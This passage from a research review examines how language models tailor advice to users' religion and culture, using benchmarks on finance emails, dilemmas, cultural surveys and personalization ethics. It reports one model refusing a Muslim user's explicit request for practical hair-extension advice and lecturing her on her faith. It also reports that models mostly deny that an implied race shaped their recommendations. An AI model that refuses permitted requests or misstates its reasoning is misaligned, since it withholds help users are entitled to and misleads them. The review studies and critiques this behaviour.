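Some emails also seemed presumptuous. When the prompt gave a religion for the adviser but not the client, the email drew on the adviser's religion in 21 of the 27 combinations of religion, product and model. Khan and colleagues object that such a client may have a different faith or none. But asking for an email from a Muslim adviser is close to asking the model to adopt a persona, and a person who includes that detail probably wants it to show. Nobody in the experiment described their own religion, so the results are only a rough guide to what happens when a user says "I'm Hindu" and asks for advice.

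The experiment also couldn't show whether religion changes the underlying recommendation, because every prompt told the model to promote the product. Khan and colleagues say they didn't study such changes, but they mention that advice to Muslim clients tended to leave out non-Islamic investments, which would affect the content of the advice as well as its style. To measure changes in the recommendation, researchers would have to let the models choose between products or advise against buying.

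### Life insurance, tone and vocabulary

About 12.5% of the life insurance emails had no religious framing, compared with 18% of those about stocks. Khan and colleagues suggest that insurance brings up death and family duty, which religious writing often discusses, while stocks call for technical language. Their breakdown by product, which seems to cover 48 emails for each, fits this explanation. Terms from a particular tradition appeared in 36 insurance emails and 15 stock emails, while financial reasoning appeared in 11 insurance emails and 47 stock emails.

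The overall difference is small, though. On a scale from 0 (no religious framing) to 2 (explicit framing), insurance emails scored about 0.11 higher than stock emails, and the difference wasn't significant at the 5% level in any of the six regressions.

Khan and colleagues also report that the models were more deferential to Muslim and Hindu clients ("you may wish to consider") and more direct with Christians and clients with no stated religion ("you should"). This evidence is weak because ChatGPT helped to code the emails, including its own, and the results look odd. Of the 242 emails coded as formal, 107 came from ChatGPT, 134 from Grok and only one from Gemini, which is hard to believe given that Gemini wrote 144 business emails.

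The models used Islamic terms such as "Sharia" and "halal" more often and more fluently than Hindu ones such as "Lakshmi", the goddess of wealth, or "Grihastha", the householder stage of life. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the models' training data. Another likely reason is that Islamic finance is an industry with its own products. A client can learn something about a fund from the term "Sharia-compliant", but a reference to Lakshmi in an email about buying a house is probably just decorative.

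Models also treat religions differently when faith is the subject of the question. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, told 20 models that a user had belonged to one religion all their life and felt drawn to another. On average, the models supported joining Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism more than leaving them, and tended to do the opposite for atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses. This doesn't show whether naming one of these religions would affect advice about something else.

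### When nobody mentions religion

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) have the opposite complaint. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, they argue that models leave religion out of everyday guidance where many people would find it useful. Their AllFaith benchmark has 150 questions about matters such as grief, marriage, forgiveness and honesty, none of which mentions religion. They put each question once to 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A model judge gave full credit for any reference to a religious idea, practice or leader, even in passing. The average score was 0.084, so about 8% of answers mentioned religion.

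For comparison, 1,125 American adults each rated ten questions from a pool of 343 on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average rating was around 3 ("maybe"), and more religious people gave higher ratings. Across the pool, people's expectations correlated only weakly with what the models did (0.257).

The 8% figure can't be generalized to everyday questions, because Wingate and colleagues kept only the 150 questions with the greatest mismatch between people's expectations and the models' answers. The correlation is more informative because it uses the whole pool of questions, but the survey described them as "ethical, moral or religious", which may have raised expectations. It also asked about a conversation between two ordinary people, not one with an AI assistant.

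Some of the supposed omissions are also debatable. GPT-5.4 lost credit for answering "How old is the universe?" with 13.8 billion years and not mentioning creation stories. When a user said they had made a lot of mistakes in the past year, GPT-5.4 suggested talking to a therapist, a counsellor, a "spiritual advisor" or a mentor, but still received a zero.

Wingate and colleagues conclude that models mention religion more readily for abstract questions, such as what happens after death, than for practical problems. However, they are inconsistent about grief, which they list among the higher-scoring topics in one place and among the lowest in another.

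### The same dilemma with and without a stated faith

Both complaints could be right if models ignore religion until someone mentions it and then rely on it heavily. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tested this with 140 dilemmas, most of which could happen to anyone, such as a colleague taking credit for the user's work. It compared versions that didn't mention the user's religion with versions in which the user was a practising Muslim.

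On dilemmas unrelated to Islam, the seven general-purpose models cited the Quran or hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did) in 0% to 4% of first replies when the user's faith was unstated, and in 64% to 98% when it was stated. An eighth system, an Islamic assistant called Ansari, cited them about 97% of the time whether or not the user's faith was stated.

Those citations aren't necessarily decoration. "Practising" describes the user's observance as well as their religion, and a practising Muslim may want to know what the Quran says. The advice also scored higher, on a scale from −1 to 1, when the faith was stated:

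| Model | Faith unstated | Faith stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.26 | 0.28 |

But the two model judges scored the advice against Islamic texts, so the higher scores mainly show that the advice became more Islamic. The judges gave the same rating only 66% of the time. Kadous and Olsen say scholars still need to review the dilemmas and the choice of texts.

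One case shows how this scoring can reward presumption. A woman who has said she is a practising Muslim wants to wear hair extensions, which the benchmark treats as forbidden, to a wedding. She asks the assistant to leave religion out of it and tell her which pieces look most natural. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, reminding her of her faith, and received the highest rating, while Qwen3-235B gave her the practical advice and received the lowest. She had said what kind of advice she wanted, so many users in her position would probably prefer Qwen's answer.

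### A fast, a date or a name

Few experiments test a religion that is only implied, and those that do mostly concern Islam. Elbadry and colleagues ran the closest comparison of stated and implied faith. They took 304 questions from a collection on Islamic finance and removed the religious terms. Each question had four possible answers: one correct and one incorrect under Islamic rules, and one of each under Western rules. They then put a short cue about the user before the question and measured how much the share of Islamic answers changed. These are the average shifts for 12 models in English, in percentage points:

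| Cue | Shift |
|---|---|
| Asking for a Sharia-compliant option | +66 |
| "I am Muslim" | +49 |
| Fasting in Ramadan or giving zakat (obligatory alms) | about +30 |
| Living in Riyadh | +24 |
| A date in the Islamic calendar | +23 |
| A Muslim name, such as Abdullah or Muhammad | +11 to +13 |
| An Arab Christian name, such as Boutros | +5 |
| Stating that one is secular | −11 |

The models clearly used implied cues, though mentioning a fast had only about three fifths of the effect of saying "I am Muslim". This is a little surprising, because someone who fasts follows at least one religious rule, so they are more likely to avoid interest too.

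Elbadry and colleagues say that models treat Arab Christian names like Muslim ones. Their evidence is thin, since Arab Christian names produced a 5-point shift and religiously neutral Arab names produced a 4-point shift, which they regard as no effect. The two larger open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-14B, show clearer signs of confusion. When users said they were Christian, these models gave *more* Islamic answers, by 14 to 37 points depending on product type. The strongest models, from Anthropic and Google, gave fewer.

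An Islamic answer can also be wrong by Islamic standards. When the user asked for a Sharia-compliant option, 57% of Gemma's Islamic answers and 66% of Qwen's were incorrect, compared with 6% to 11% for the strongest models. One of the incorrect options includes a made-up 30% deposit requirement and makes the customer liable for damage before they take possession. A false rule like this could harm the Muslim buying a flat much more than an unwanted quotation from the Quran would.

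The multiple-choice format forced the models to choose between the Islamic and Western rules, so they couldn't explain both kinds of mortgage and let the user decide. The format therefore can't distinguish adapting to the user's religion where it is relevant from presuming too much from it.

In Kadous and Olsen's study of free-form advice, the general-purpose models cited scripture in 20% to 55% of first replies when a dilemma depended on an Islamic practice such as fasting but the user's faith was unstated. Because these dilemmas are about Islam, the models may have been responding to the subject rather than to the user's presumed religion. Health advice can also depend on an implied faith. Varadarajan and colleagues give the example of a fasting patient who needs to take medicine after sunset.

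Hints from earlier chats are harder for assistants to use. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory systems could find an old conversation that revealed something about the user, such as their religion, when the new question was about something like nacho toppings. On the hardest questions, which involved religion or culture, age or location, a standard system ranked the relevant conversation in its top five results less than 1% of the time. But the test assumes that a user's religion settles which toppings are right, so a Muslim who eats pork could get a "correct" answer they don't want.

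## Does naming a culture exaggerate it or flatten it?

Naming a country usually changes a model's answer, but researchers disagree about whether the change is too large or too small. Two papers from September 2026 seem to contradict each other. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that models told to be an average person from a country made countries look far more different than they are. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) found that stronger models, when asked to estimate opinions in named societies, made the societies look far too similar.

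Neither paper tested advice, but both are relevant to it because, when it is clear that a user is Kenyan, an assistant will probably draw on the same information about Kenya that it uses to answer a survey.

### A country alone, or a whole life story

Chae and colleagues had four open-weight models answer six World Values Survey questions, on subjects such as abortion, happiness and respect for authority, as people from Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. The models also took a 50-item personality test as people from Argentina, Australia and India. Each model played 300 respondents per country. Some personas were described only as an "average human being" born and living in the country, which is nearly the instruction that Tao and colleagues tested. Others also had an age, a job, an income, a religion, political views and more than a dozen other attributes.

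To measure how different the countries looked, the researchers compared each country's answers with the average of all the countries. If p_c,q is the share of people in country c who chose each answer to question q, and p̄_q is the average of those shares across countries, then

Cultural divergence = average over all countries and questions of D(p_c,q, p̄_q)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they have no answer in common. It depends on entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is higher when answers are more evenly spread:

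D(p, r) = H((p + r)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(r)

The final score is the models' cultural divergence divided by that of real people. A score above 100% means the models exaggerate the differences between countries, and a score below 100% means they flatten them.

| Model | Values, country only | Values, detailed | Personality, country only | Personality, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 289% | 16% | 389% | 32% |
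| Qwen3.5-9B | 461% | 28% | 384% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 439% | 27% | 501% | 31% |
| Llama-2-13B | 184% | 14% | 265% | 59% |

The country-only personas exaggerated the differences in every case, and the detailed ones shrank them. An intermediate method, which expanded one-line character sketches into short profiles, scored between 44% and 99%.

These percentages make both distortions sound larger than they are. As a check, the researchers increased every country's difference from the average in the real survey answers by half. The score rose to 254% for values and 231% for personality, because it grows roughly with the square of the differences. If all the differences change in proportion, a score of 500% means they are a little more than twice their real size, and a score of 25% means they are about half.

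The detailed personas look best by the usual standard, because their answers were closer to each country's real answers than the other methods' were in six of the eight comparisons. They could flatten the differences between countries and still score best because the real differences are small compared with the models' other errors. Removing those differences from the real values data entirely would introduce an error only 9.3% as large as the models' typical one. A researcher who checked only how close the answers were would therefore tend to pick the method that flattens most.

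But the flattening may come from the personas rather than the models. The researchers drew the personal details from the same list for every country, so a simulated Kenyan and a simulated German were equally likely to be rich, married or highly educated. This removed some of the real difference between the two countries before the model answered.

### Ninety societies that look too similar

Eriksson and colleagues used the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate a behaviour is in a given situation, from −2.5 to +2.5. The survey combines 15 behaviours, such as kissing, arguing and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios. The researchers gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a scenario and the name of a society, and asked for the average rating people there would give.

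To see whether a model's differences between societies were the right size, they divided the standard deviation of its estimates across societies by that of the survey averages. They also correlated its estimates with the survey averages to see whether it correctly identified which societies were stricter about a behaviour.

| Model | Size of differences (1 = real size) | Correlation with the survey |
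|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 |

All four models made the differences less than half their real size. The correlations are also low, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Allowing for noise in the survey and the models raises the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

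The models did much better on kissing and flirting. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing but only 0.07 for talking. When respondents found kissing or flirting objectionable, they often called it vulgar. The researchers suggest that models have more to learn from in these cases because people write more about cultural differences in vulgarity than about ordinary behaviour.

Within a single society, the models spread their ratings of the 150 scenarios more widely than real people did, so they weren't simply avoiding extreme numbers. Their ratings also correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87. The models seem to be good at predicting which behaviours people accept, but much worse at predicting how this varies from place to place.

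The survey isn't nationally representative. On average, 70% of each society's respondents were students, and the average age was 28. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, it matched the students' answers hardly any better. If students around the world are more alike than older people are, the real differences between societies are larger than the survey suggests, and the models flatten them even more.

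Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. For three of the models, these default ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States. Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. The defaults matched the models' estimates for the United States better than they matched real Americans' ratings, which ranked between 4th and 24th closest among the 90 societies.

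### More variety in the local language

For 16 societies and 30 scenarios, the researchers repeated the test in the language of the survey, still naming the society.

| Model | Size of differences, English | Size, local language | Correlation, English | Correlation, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
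| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Using the local language made societies look more different, but the correlations improved only modestly. The differences between societies in Claude's answers doubled, for example, while its correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.29. Some of the extra variety may come from the language itself and have little to do with norms.

To check this, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When they asked about each country in its own language, GPT-5.4 and Gemini matched the survey's differences between countries slightly better than they did in English, but the improvements were no larger than their standard errors. GPT-5 and Claude didn't improve. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the real difference between them in either English or Arabic.

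### Imitating one person and estimating an average

The two papers set different tasks, which could explain why their results differ. Chae and colleagues asked for one average person's answer, while Eriksson and colleagues asked for the average of many people's answers.

Suppose 60% of people in one country would answer yes to a question, and 40% in another. A model that imitates a typical person from each country could reasonably answer yes every time for the first and no every time for the second. A model that estimates the percentages with some uncertainty might output 55% and 45%.

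| Source of the answers | Yes, first country | Yes, second country | Cultural divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 0.007 |
| Model imitating a typical person | 100% | 0% | 0.311 |
| Model estimating the percentages | 55% | 45% | 0.002 |

The two countries average to a 50–50 split in every row. For the real people, halfway between 60–40 and 50–50 is 55–45. The divergence is therefore H(55–45) − ½H(60–40) − ½H(50–50) = 0.993 − 0.485 − 0.500, or about 0.007 before rounding. For the imitating model, it is H(75–25) − ½H(100–0) − ½H(50–50) = 0.811 − 0 − 0.500 = 0.311.

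The imitating model matches the majority view in both countries, but it makes the divergence about 43 times too large because it leaves out everyone who disagrees. The cautious estimate makes it about a quarter of its real size. A single model could exaggerate or flatten the same two countries, depending on the task it is given.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 came closer to a country's survey answers when it predicted them than when it adopted the persona of someone from that country.

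But the task can't be the whole explanation, because a model can flatten the differences between countries even when it is imitating people. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small open-weight models answer European Social Survey questions in the first person, as residents of 30 countries. In the main tests with one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, adding the country's name to a respondent's age and gender raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Yet with the country named and no fuller profile, the simulated averages varied only 22% as much between countries as the real ones.

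The result may also depend on how researchers measure the differences. Suppose people answer a question on a scale from 0 to 10, averaging 5 in one country and 7 in another, with answers in both countries spread widely around the average. A model that always answers 6 for the first country and 7 for the second halves the difference between the averages, which counts as flattening on Eriksson and colleagues' measure. Chae and colleagues' measure ignores how far apart the options are. Because the model's answers for the two countries never overlap, it scores 0.311 on that measure, which counts as a caricature.

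The papers also used different models and questions, so none of these explanations is certain. A good test would ask the same models the same questions under both instructions, then score the answers with both measures.

### Moving a long way in the wrong direction

Neither the size of a change nor the distance between countries shows whether an answer has moved towards the country in the prompt. Chae and colleagues point out that their score could stay the same if two countries swapped places.

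Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, did check the direction. They gave eight models a 24-question survey by Hofstede, the psychologist whose national scores Kharchenko and colleagues used. The prompt was "You are an average person answering a survey question", with or without a country added, such as "from Japan". They scored the answers on Hofstede's six dimensions, then added up the differences from a country's published scores.

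| Prompt | GPT-5 to US | GPT-5 to Japan | DeepSeek-V3.1 to US | DeepSeek-V3.1 to Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country | 87 | 255 | 52 | 252 |
| Japan | 318 | 253 | 178 | 98 |

The Japan prompt moved both models' scores away from those of the United States, but only DeepSeek-V3.1's ended up much closer to Japan's. GPT-5's scores changed more but ended up almost no closer. Its individualism score fell from 78 to −4 and its indulgence score from 84 to −11, on scales with a midpoint of 50, and Luther and Brown conclude that it moved too far. On the dimension Hofstede calls masculinity, where Japan's published score is very high, GPT-5 moved in the wrong direction, from 68 to 22, while DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 43 to 70.

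When prompted to answer as a French person, all eight models scored closer to the United States than to France. GPT-5 was even slightly closer to the published American scores when answering as a French person (a distance of 75) than as an American (83).

These distances are less precise than they look. Each of Hofstede's dimensions includes a constant that the researcher chooses, and the constants behind the published country scores aren't public. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) therefore argues that researchers can't reliably measure how far a model is from a country. The masculinity result is more reliable because it also appears when GPT-5's answers are compared only with each other. GPT-5 scored 68 as an American and 22 as a Japanese person.

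Asseri and Asseri avoid the problem by comparing a model's Saudi personas with its American ones, so that the constants cancel out. Their model, TypeSafe's JEV, gives a probability for each answer option and doesn't write text. If d is the list of differences between its Saudi and American scores, and h is the list of published differences, then

Share covered = (d · h) / ‖h‖²

Overall discrepancy = ‖d − h‖ / ‖h‖

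The share measures how far the answers moved in the published direction, and the discrepancy also counts movement in other directions. In English, JEV covered 87% of the published difference, which sounds excellent, but its overall discrepancy was 62%. The individual dimensions explain why:

| Dimension | JEV, Saudi minus US | Published, Saudi minus US |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +37 | +55 |
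| Individualism | −74 | −66 |
| Masculinity | +10 | −2 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +16 | +34 |
| Long-term orientation | −33 | +10 |
| Indulgence | −43 | −16 |

JEV flattened the difference in power distance, exaggerated the one in indulgence and reversed the one in long-term orientation. A single figure for whether a model exaggerates Saudi culture would hide these three different results.

The format of a question can also reverse a result. Wang found that Qwen 2.5 7B ranked countries backwards on 11 of 42 questions, including two about gay rights. On ten of the 11, the response scale ran against the direction of the question, and the prompt gave only a range of numbers. When Wang described the ends of the scale in words, naming the country mostly improved such rankings. The model had probably misread the scale, and its information about the countries may have been accurate. A misread scale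 is a less likely explanation for GPT-5's Japanese answers, because Luther and Brown described every point on their scale.

In personal dilemmas, naming Japan also moved the advice further from the survey score, but the survey questions matched those dilemmas too poorly to show that the advice was wrong.

### Closer to the group, further from the person

A user asking for advice cares more about whether the answer suits them than about the average for their country. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with those of 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Seven models answered 55 questions for each respondent, with no information about the person, with a short profile, or after a conversation based on the profile. The profiles gave age, education, occupation, social class, immigration status and continent, but not country. A Japanese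 and an Indian respondent would both have been described as from Asia, so the results can't show how saying "I am from India" would change the answers.

The profiles improved the fit for five of the seven models. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation between the model's answers and the person's own rose from 0.584 to 0.613. To find out whether this came at the expense of individuality, the researchers calculated the typical answers of each person's group, such as people with the same level of education. They then counted how often the model's answers for someone were closer to the group's centre than that person's own answers were:

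Pull rate = share of people for whom ‖model's answers − group centre‖ < ‖own answers − group centre‖

Another real person from the same group would be closer to the centre about half the time, so the expected rate is about 50%. The rate was 80.8% for GPT-5.1 and 83.2% for Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to estimate what chance would produce, and five models, including these two, exceeded it for every characteristic in the profile. When given profiles, most models also exaggerated the differences between groups while making the people within each group seem too alike.

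A high rate isn't necessarily a mistake. If a forecaster knows only a woman's age, education and continent, the best guess about her opinions is close to the average for people like her. A forecaster who always guessed the group's typical answers would have a rate near 100% and might still be the most accurate available. The guess becomes a problem when an assistant treats it as information about the woman herself.

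Spreading the details through a conversation about careers or investments lowered the rate for every model. GPT-5.1's fell to 32.4%, but Qwen2.5-72B's fell only to 71.7%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a short label evokes a stereotype of the group, whereas a conversation also contains evidence about the individual. They found a similar pattern for three of four models in 80 real conversations.

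But an answer further from the group's centre isn't necessarily closer to the person's own. After the conversations, GPT-5.1's answers correlated with people's own at 0.539 for careers and 0.574 for investments, both lower than with no information. Qwen2.5-72B kept most of its improvement in fit, but also most of its pull towards the centre. The conversations therefore reduced stereotyping by this measure, but the results don't show that the models represented individuals any better.

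Variety can be misleading too. In a repeat of one of Wang's tests, 95% of the variation among a model's simulated residents of the same country was random and changed from one run to the next. In the main tests, the median correlation between real individuals' answers and those of their simulated versions was at most 0.028, compared with 0.210 for a simple statistical model using five demographic facts. More varied answers would therefore help Indian users only if the variation reflected something real about each user.

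### Caricature in writing

Surveys describe a culture in numbers, but people often recognise a caricature by its wording. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) provided an early way to measure caricature in text. They define a caricature as an answer that is distinguishable from the default answer, which they call individuation, and that exaggerates the features that distinguish the group. By this definition, an answer can differ from the default because of someone's background without being a caricature.

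Suppose a model writes a comment about computers as a member of some group. The method has three steps:

1. Generate comments about computers by an unspecified person, and comments by a member of the group with no set topic.
2. Train a classifier to tell the group member's comments about computers from the unspecified person's. If it can't, there is no caricature.
3. Measure whether the group member's comments about computers are closer in meaning to typical text about computers or to typical text about the group.

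The last step scores the text from about 0, if it is as focused on the topic as the default, to about 1, if it reads as though no topic had been given. In one example, GPT-4 wrote about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, and the result was mostly about identity. By this measure, GPT-4 was most prone to caricature with political groups, marginalised racial and ethnic groups, and broad, uncontroversial topics.

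The method is easy to use because it needs no data from real people, but without that data it can't show whether members of the group write differently about computers.

Newer studies mostly ask models to describe themselves in character. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested five open-weight models with 15 combinations of race and gender. They stated the group in some prompts ("a Hispanic woman") and implied it with a title and surname in others ("Ms. Hernandez"). They counted the words that appeared significantly more often for one group than for a White or male reference group, and measured how much the descriptions varied within each group.

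Names led to less stereotyped descriptions than labels did. Presenting the persona's details as an interview also reduced stereotyping. The result for names is some of the most direct support for the suspicion that stated cues bring out more caricature than implied ones, though it concerns personas and American groups, not users asking for advice. The comparison also slightly favours names, because each group had ten different names with ten descriptions each, and the names themselves could have added variety.

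In one sign of stereotyping, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas weren't in English, even though all the prompts were. For other racial groups, the figure was at most 0.8%. Bigger models weren't better. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 did best overall, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* describes how researchers asked 141 people and more than 1,500 personas, played by models such as GPT-4o, the same questions about their lives. A chatbot playing a 50-year-old African American woman talked about gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. Real people might mention one or two of these, but they talked more about their work, children, volunteering and health.

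The comparison is a little unfair, because a real woman has a whole life to describe, while the model had only a few demographic facts and had to either invent something or talk about those facts. A user who asks for advice about a job offer gives the model much more to work with. But nationality can also affect answers about a specific event. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) gave four models 110 nationality personas and asked what emotion an event would cause. In one case, the American persona responded with anger and the Zambian one with sadness. The differences between nationalities reflected overgeneralised cultural norms.

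### Four measures, and which have been tried on advice

"Exaggerating a culture" can refer to several things, and researchers have tested some of them much more on surveys than on advice:

- *Distance between groups* is how different the answers for, say, Indians and Swedes are, compared with the real difference. The evidence comes almost entirely from surveys. The audit of family and work dilemmas scored advice for users from different countries, but it had no reliable real distance for comparison.
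- *Spread within a group* is how much the answers for different Indians vary. This evidence is also mostly from surveys. In advice, Kantharuban and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B recommended the same few neighbourhoods to nearly all users who said they were Black. Veselovsky and colleagues found that stories and other open-ended answers became slightly more alike when the user stated a country.
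- *Direction* is whether the answer moves towards the group's real views or customs. Researchers have tested this on advice more than the other measures. Naming the country usually improved etiquette advice in CultureLens, but the results for personal dilemmas are much less clear.
- *Stereotyped wording* is how much an answer relies on clichés about the group. Most tests use self-descriptions, simulated comments or stories. The closest test on advice is Khan and colleagues' count of religious language in financial emails, which had no emails by real advisers for comparison.

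Improving an assistant on one of these measures can make it worse on another. An assistant that gave every user the same advice would avoid cultural clichés, but it would also erase differences between and within groups. Adding random variation would increase the spread within each group without making the advice more suitable for anyone.

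## When an assistant should act on a background the user did not state

Assistants can often infer a user's background from a name, a language or a custom, but it isn't obvious that they should use it. Suppose Karthik, whose family home is in Chennai, asks whether to take a job abroad that his parents oppose. He hasn't said that he is Indian. An assistant could follow at least four policies:

- Act on a well-supported guess about where he is from.
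- Adapt the advice only if he states his background or asks for adapted advice.
- Respond to the practices and values he reveals, whatever group they suggest.
- Give general advice and explain which circumstances would change it.

### Acting on a good guess

Considerate people use what they notice about someone's background. A shopkeeper who hears a French accent might give a distance in kilometres, and a friend who knows Chennai might ask Karthik who will look after his parents when they are old. The best argument for letting an assistant do the same is that ignoring these signs doesn't make its advice neutral. Arif and colleagues found that default etiquette advice suits English-speaking countries best, so an assistant that ignores Karthik's connection to Chennai may give him advice better suited to an Australian.

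But Karthik can tell what a friend has assumed and correct it, whereas he sees only the assistant's advice. If the advice leaves out the option of defying his parents, he has no reason to suspect that his name is why. Asking the assistant may not help, since models mostly deny that an implied race affected their recommendations. Some users also have good reasons to keep their religion or ethnicity private.

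### Waiting to be told

If the assistant adapts only to stated backgrounds, Karthik stays in control. He can say "I'm from India" when he thinks it matters, and he will know why the advice changed. This policy also protects a Karthik who grew up in Leeds and has never lived in India.

The burden of stating a background falls on the people the default suits least. An American can get suitable advice without mentioning America, while Karthik has to realise that the default is foreign to him and then say so. The chat histories from India and three other countries showed that few messages mention the user's background. Users may also not know which facts are relevant. Someone who is fasting might ask about a medicine without realising that the timing of meals matters.

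### Responding to the person

Suppose Karthik mentions that he sends half his salary to his parents. The assistant can discuss how the move would affect those payments without deciding whether he is Indian. It would give the same advice to a Pole who supports her parents, and it wouldn't assume that every Indian supports theirs. Relying on what the user has said is a big advantage for immigrants, converts and people from mixed families.

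The main difficulty is that people often mention a practice because they are unhappy with it. Karthik may be tired of sending the money. A woman who writes that her husband makes all the decisions may be describing her problem, and an assistant that respects the custom would then take the wrong side. The assistant therefore has to infer what users think of a practice as well as whether they follow it. The models in CCBENCH usually failed to accommodate a user's customs even when the prompt specified them. A short first message may also reveal no practices.

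### Giving the conditions

An assistant could instead tell Karthik that the job looks like a good opportunity, but that if his parents will need his care or money, he should settle that with them first. This requires no guess about him, and he can see which part applies. Researchers quoted in *What LLMs get wrong about culture*, an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, favour a similar approach. They argue that training models on one culture after another can't cover every culture, so models should recognise when cultural differences might matter, then ask a question or explain their uncertainty.

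However, almost any advice depends on dozens of conditions, and an answer that listed them all would be unreadable. The assistant has to choose a few to mention, and it may choose badly. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models already add American answers where nobody needs them. Advice presented as general can also be one culture's advice, with everyone else treated as an exception.

An assistant can reduce this problem through its wording. "If your parents rely on you" is better than "if you are Indian", because it applies to Poles who support their parents and leaves out Indians whose parents have good pensions.

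### A framework for deciding case by case

*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) argues that whether a model should adapt to an unstated background depends on the case. The paper defines implicit personalization as inferring a user's background from how they phrase a question, then tailoring the answer to it. If someone asks "What color is a football?", the spelling "color" suggests they mean an American football, which is brown. A model that didn't personalize would describe both an American football and a soccer ball, in effect giving a conditional answer.

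Their framework first asks whether a model personalizes at all. If B is the user's background and Y the answer, then it does when

P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁))

for some pair of backgrounds. "Do" means that the researcher sets the background instead of merely observing it. Nobody can directly set what a model infers, so Jin and colleagues rewrite the same question in another style and compare the answers.

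Next come three questions, each from a school of moral philosophy:

- Consequentialism: does the tailored answer do more good than the untailored one, for whom, and over what period?
- Deontology, the ethics of duties: does using the background break a law, such as one on privacy or discrimination?
- Contractualism, the ethics of rules people could agree on: would the community accept this use after discussing it, and do users know about it and consent?

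If personalization is acceptable but missing, developers should add it. If it is present but unacceptable, they could disguise the user's style before the model sees it, or try to remove the model's ability to infer the background.

Jin and colleagues' harmless case is British and American English. They put 1,650 questions to seven models, and every model's answers differed significantly depending on which spelling and vocabulary the question used. Their harmful case is giving a student a worse essay because the request was in African American English or contained a learner's mistakes. In the mixed case, a user states a false belief, such as that the Earth is flat, and then asks whether vaccination causes autism. Six models, including GPT-4, were at least 7 percentage points less accurate after a false belief than after a true one. The less accurate answers might please the user, but they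 could harm the user and other people.

By Jin and colleagues' own significance threshold, six of the seven models had at least one significant difference in essay quality between styles, although the paper concludes that only Alpaca, a small early model, did. The differences went in opposite directions in different models, so they don't show a consistent penalty for any group.

The cultural case also isn't entirely harmless, because half of its questions ask for opinions, such as whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. Telling an American that a football is brown is helpful, but giving her the typical American view of alcohol presumes that she shares it. The same problem would arise within a single answer to Karthik, who might find Indian tax rules useful but not a presumed duty to obey his parents. The three moral questions are therefore more useful for judging individual pieces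 of advice than whole applications. They also don't settle what to do when their answers conflict, as when users would benefit from personalization but haven't consented to it.

### A recipe and a marriage

The consequentialist question is easier to see with numbers, all of them invented here. Suppose a model is 80% sure of a user's background. The expected cost of acting on that guess is

Cost = (0.8 × m_same + 0.2 × m_other) × C

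C measures how bad an unsuitable answer is, m_same is the share of people with the guessed background whom the tailored answer wouldn't suit, and m_other is the same share among everyone else.

A user asks for a recipe. The model estimates an 80% chance that she is French and wants grams, and a 20% chance that she is American and wants ounces. If the wrong unit causes 2 points of nuisance, giving the recipe in grams causes an expected nuisance of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points.

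Another user asks whether to leave an unhappy marriage. The model estimates an 80% chance that she comes from a society where most people disapprove of divorce, and an answer tailored to that background favours reconciliation. Suppose that answer would be unsuitable for 60% of the women from that society who ask this question and 90% of the other women who ask it, and that unsuitable advice carries a penalty of 100 points. The expected penalty for acting on the guess is then (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9) × 100 = 66 points.

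| Response | Recipe | Marriage |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the guess | 0.4 | 66 |
| Give the default answer | 1.6 | 44 |
| Cover both possibilities | 0.5 | 27 |
| Ask a question first | 1 | 11 |

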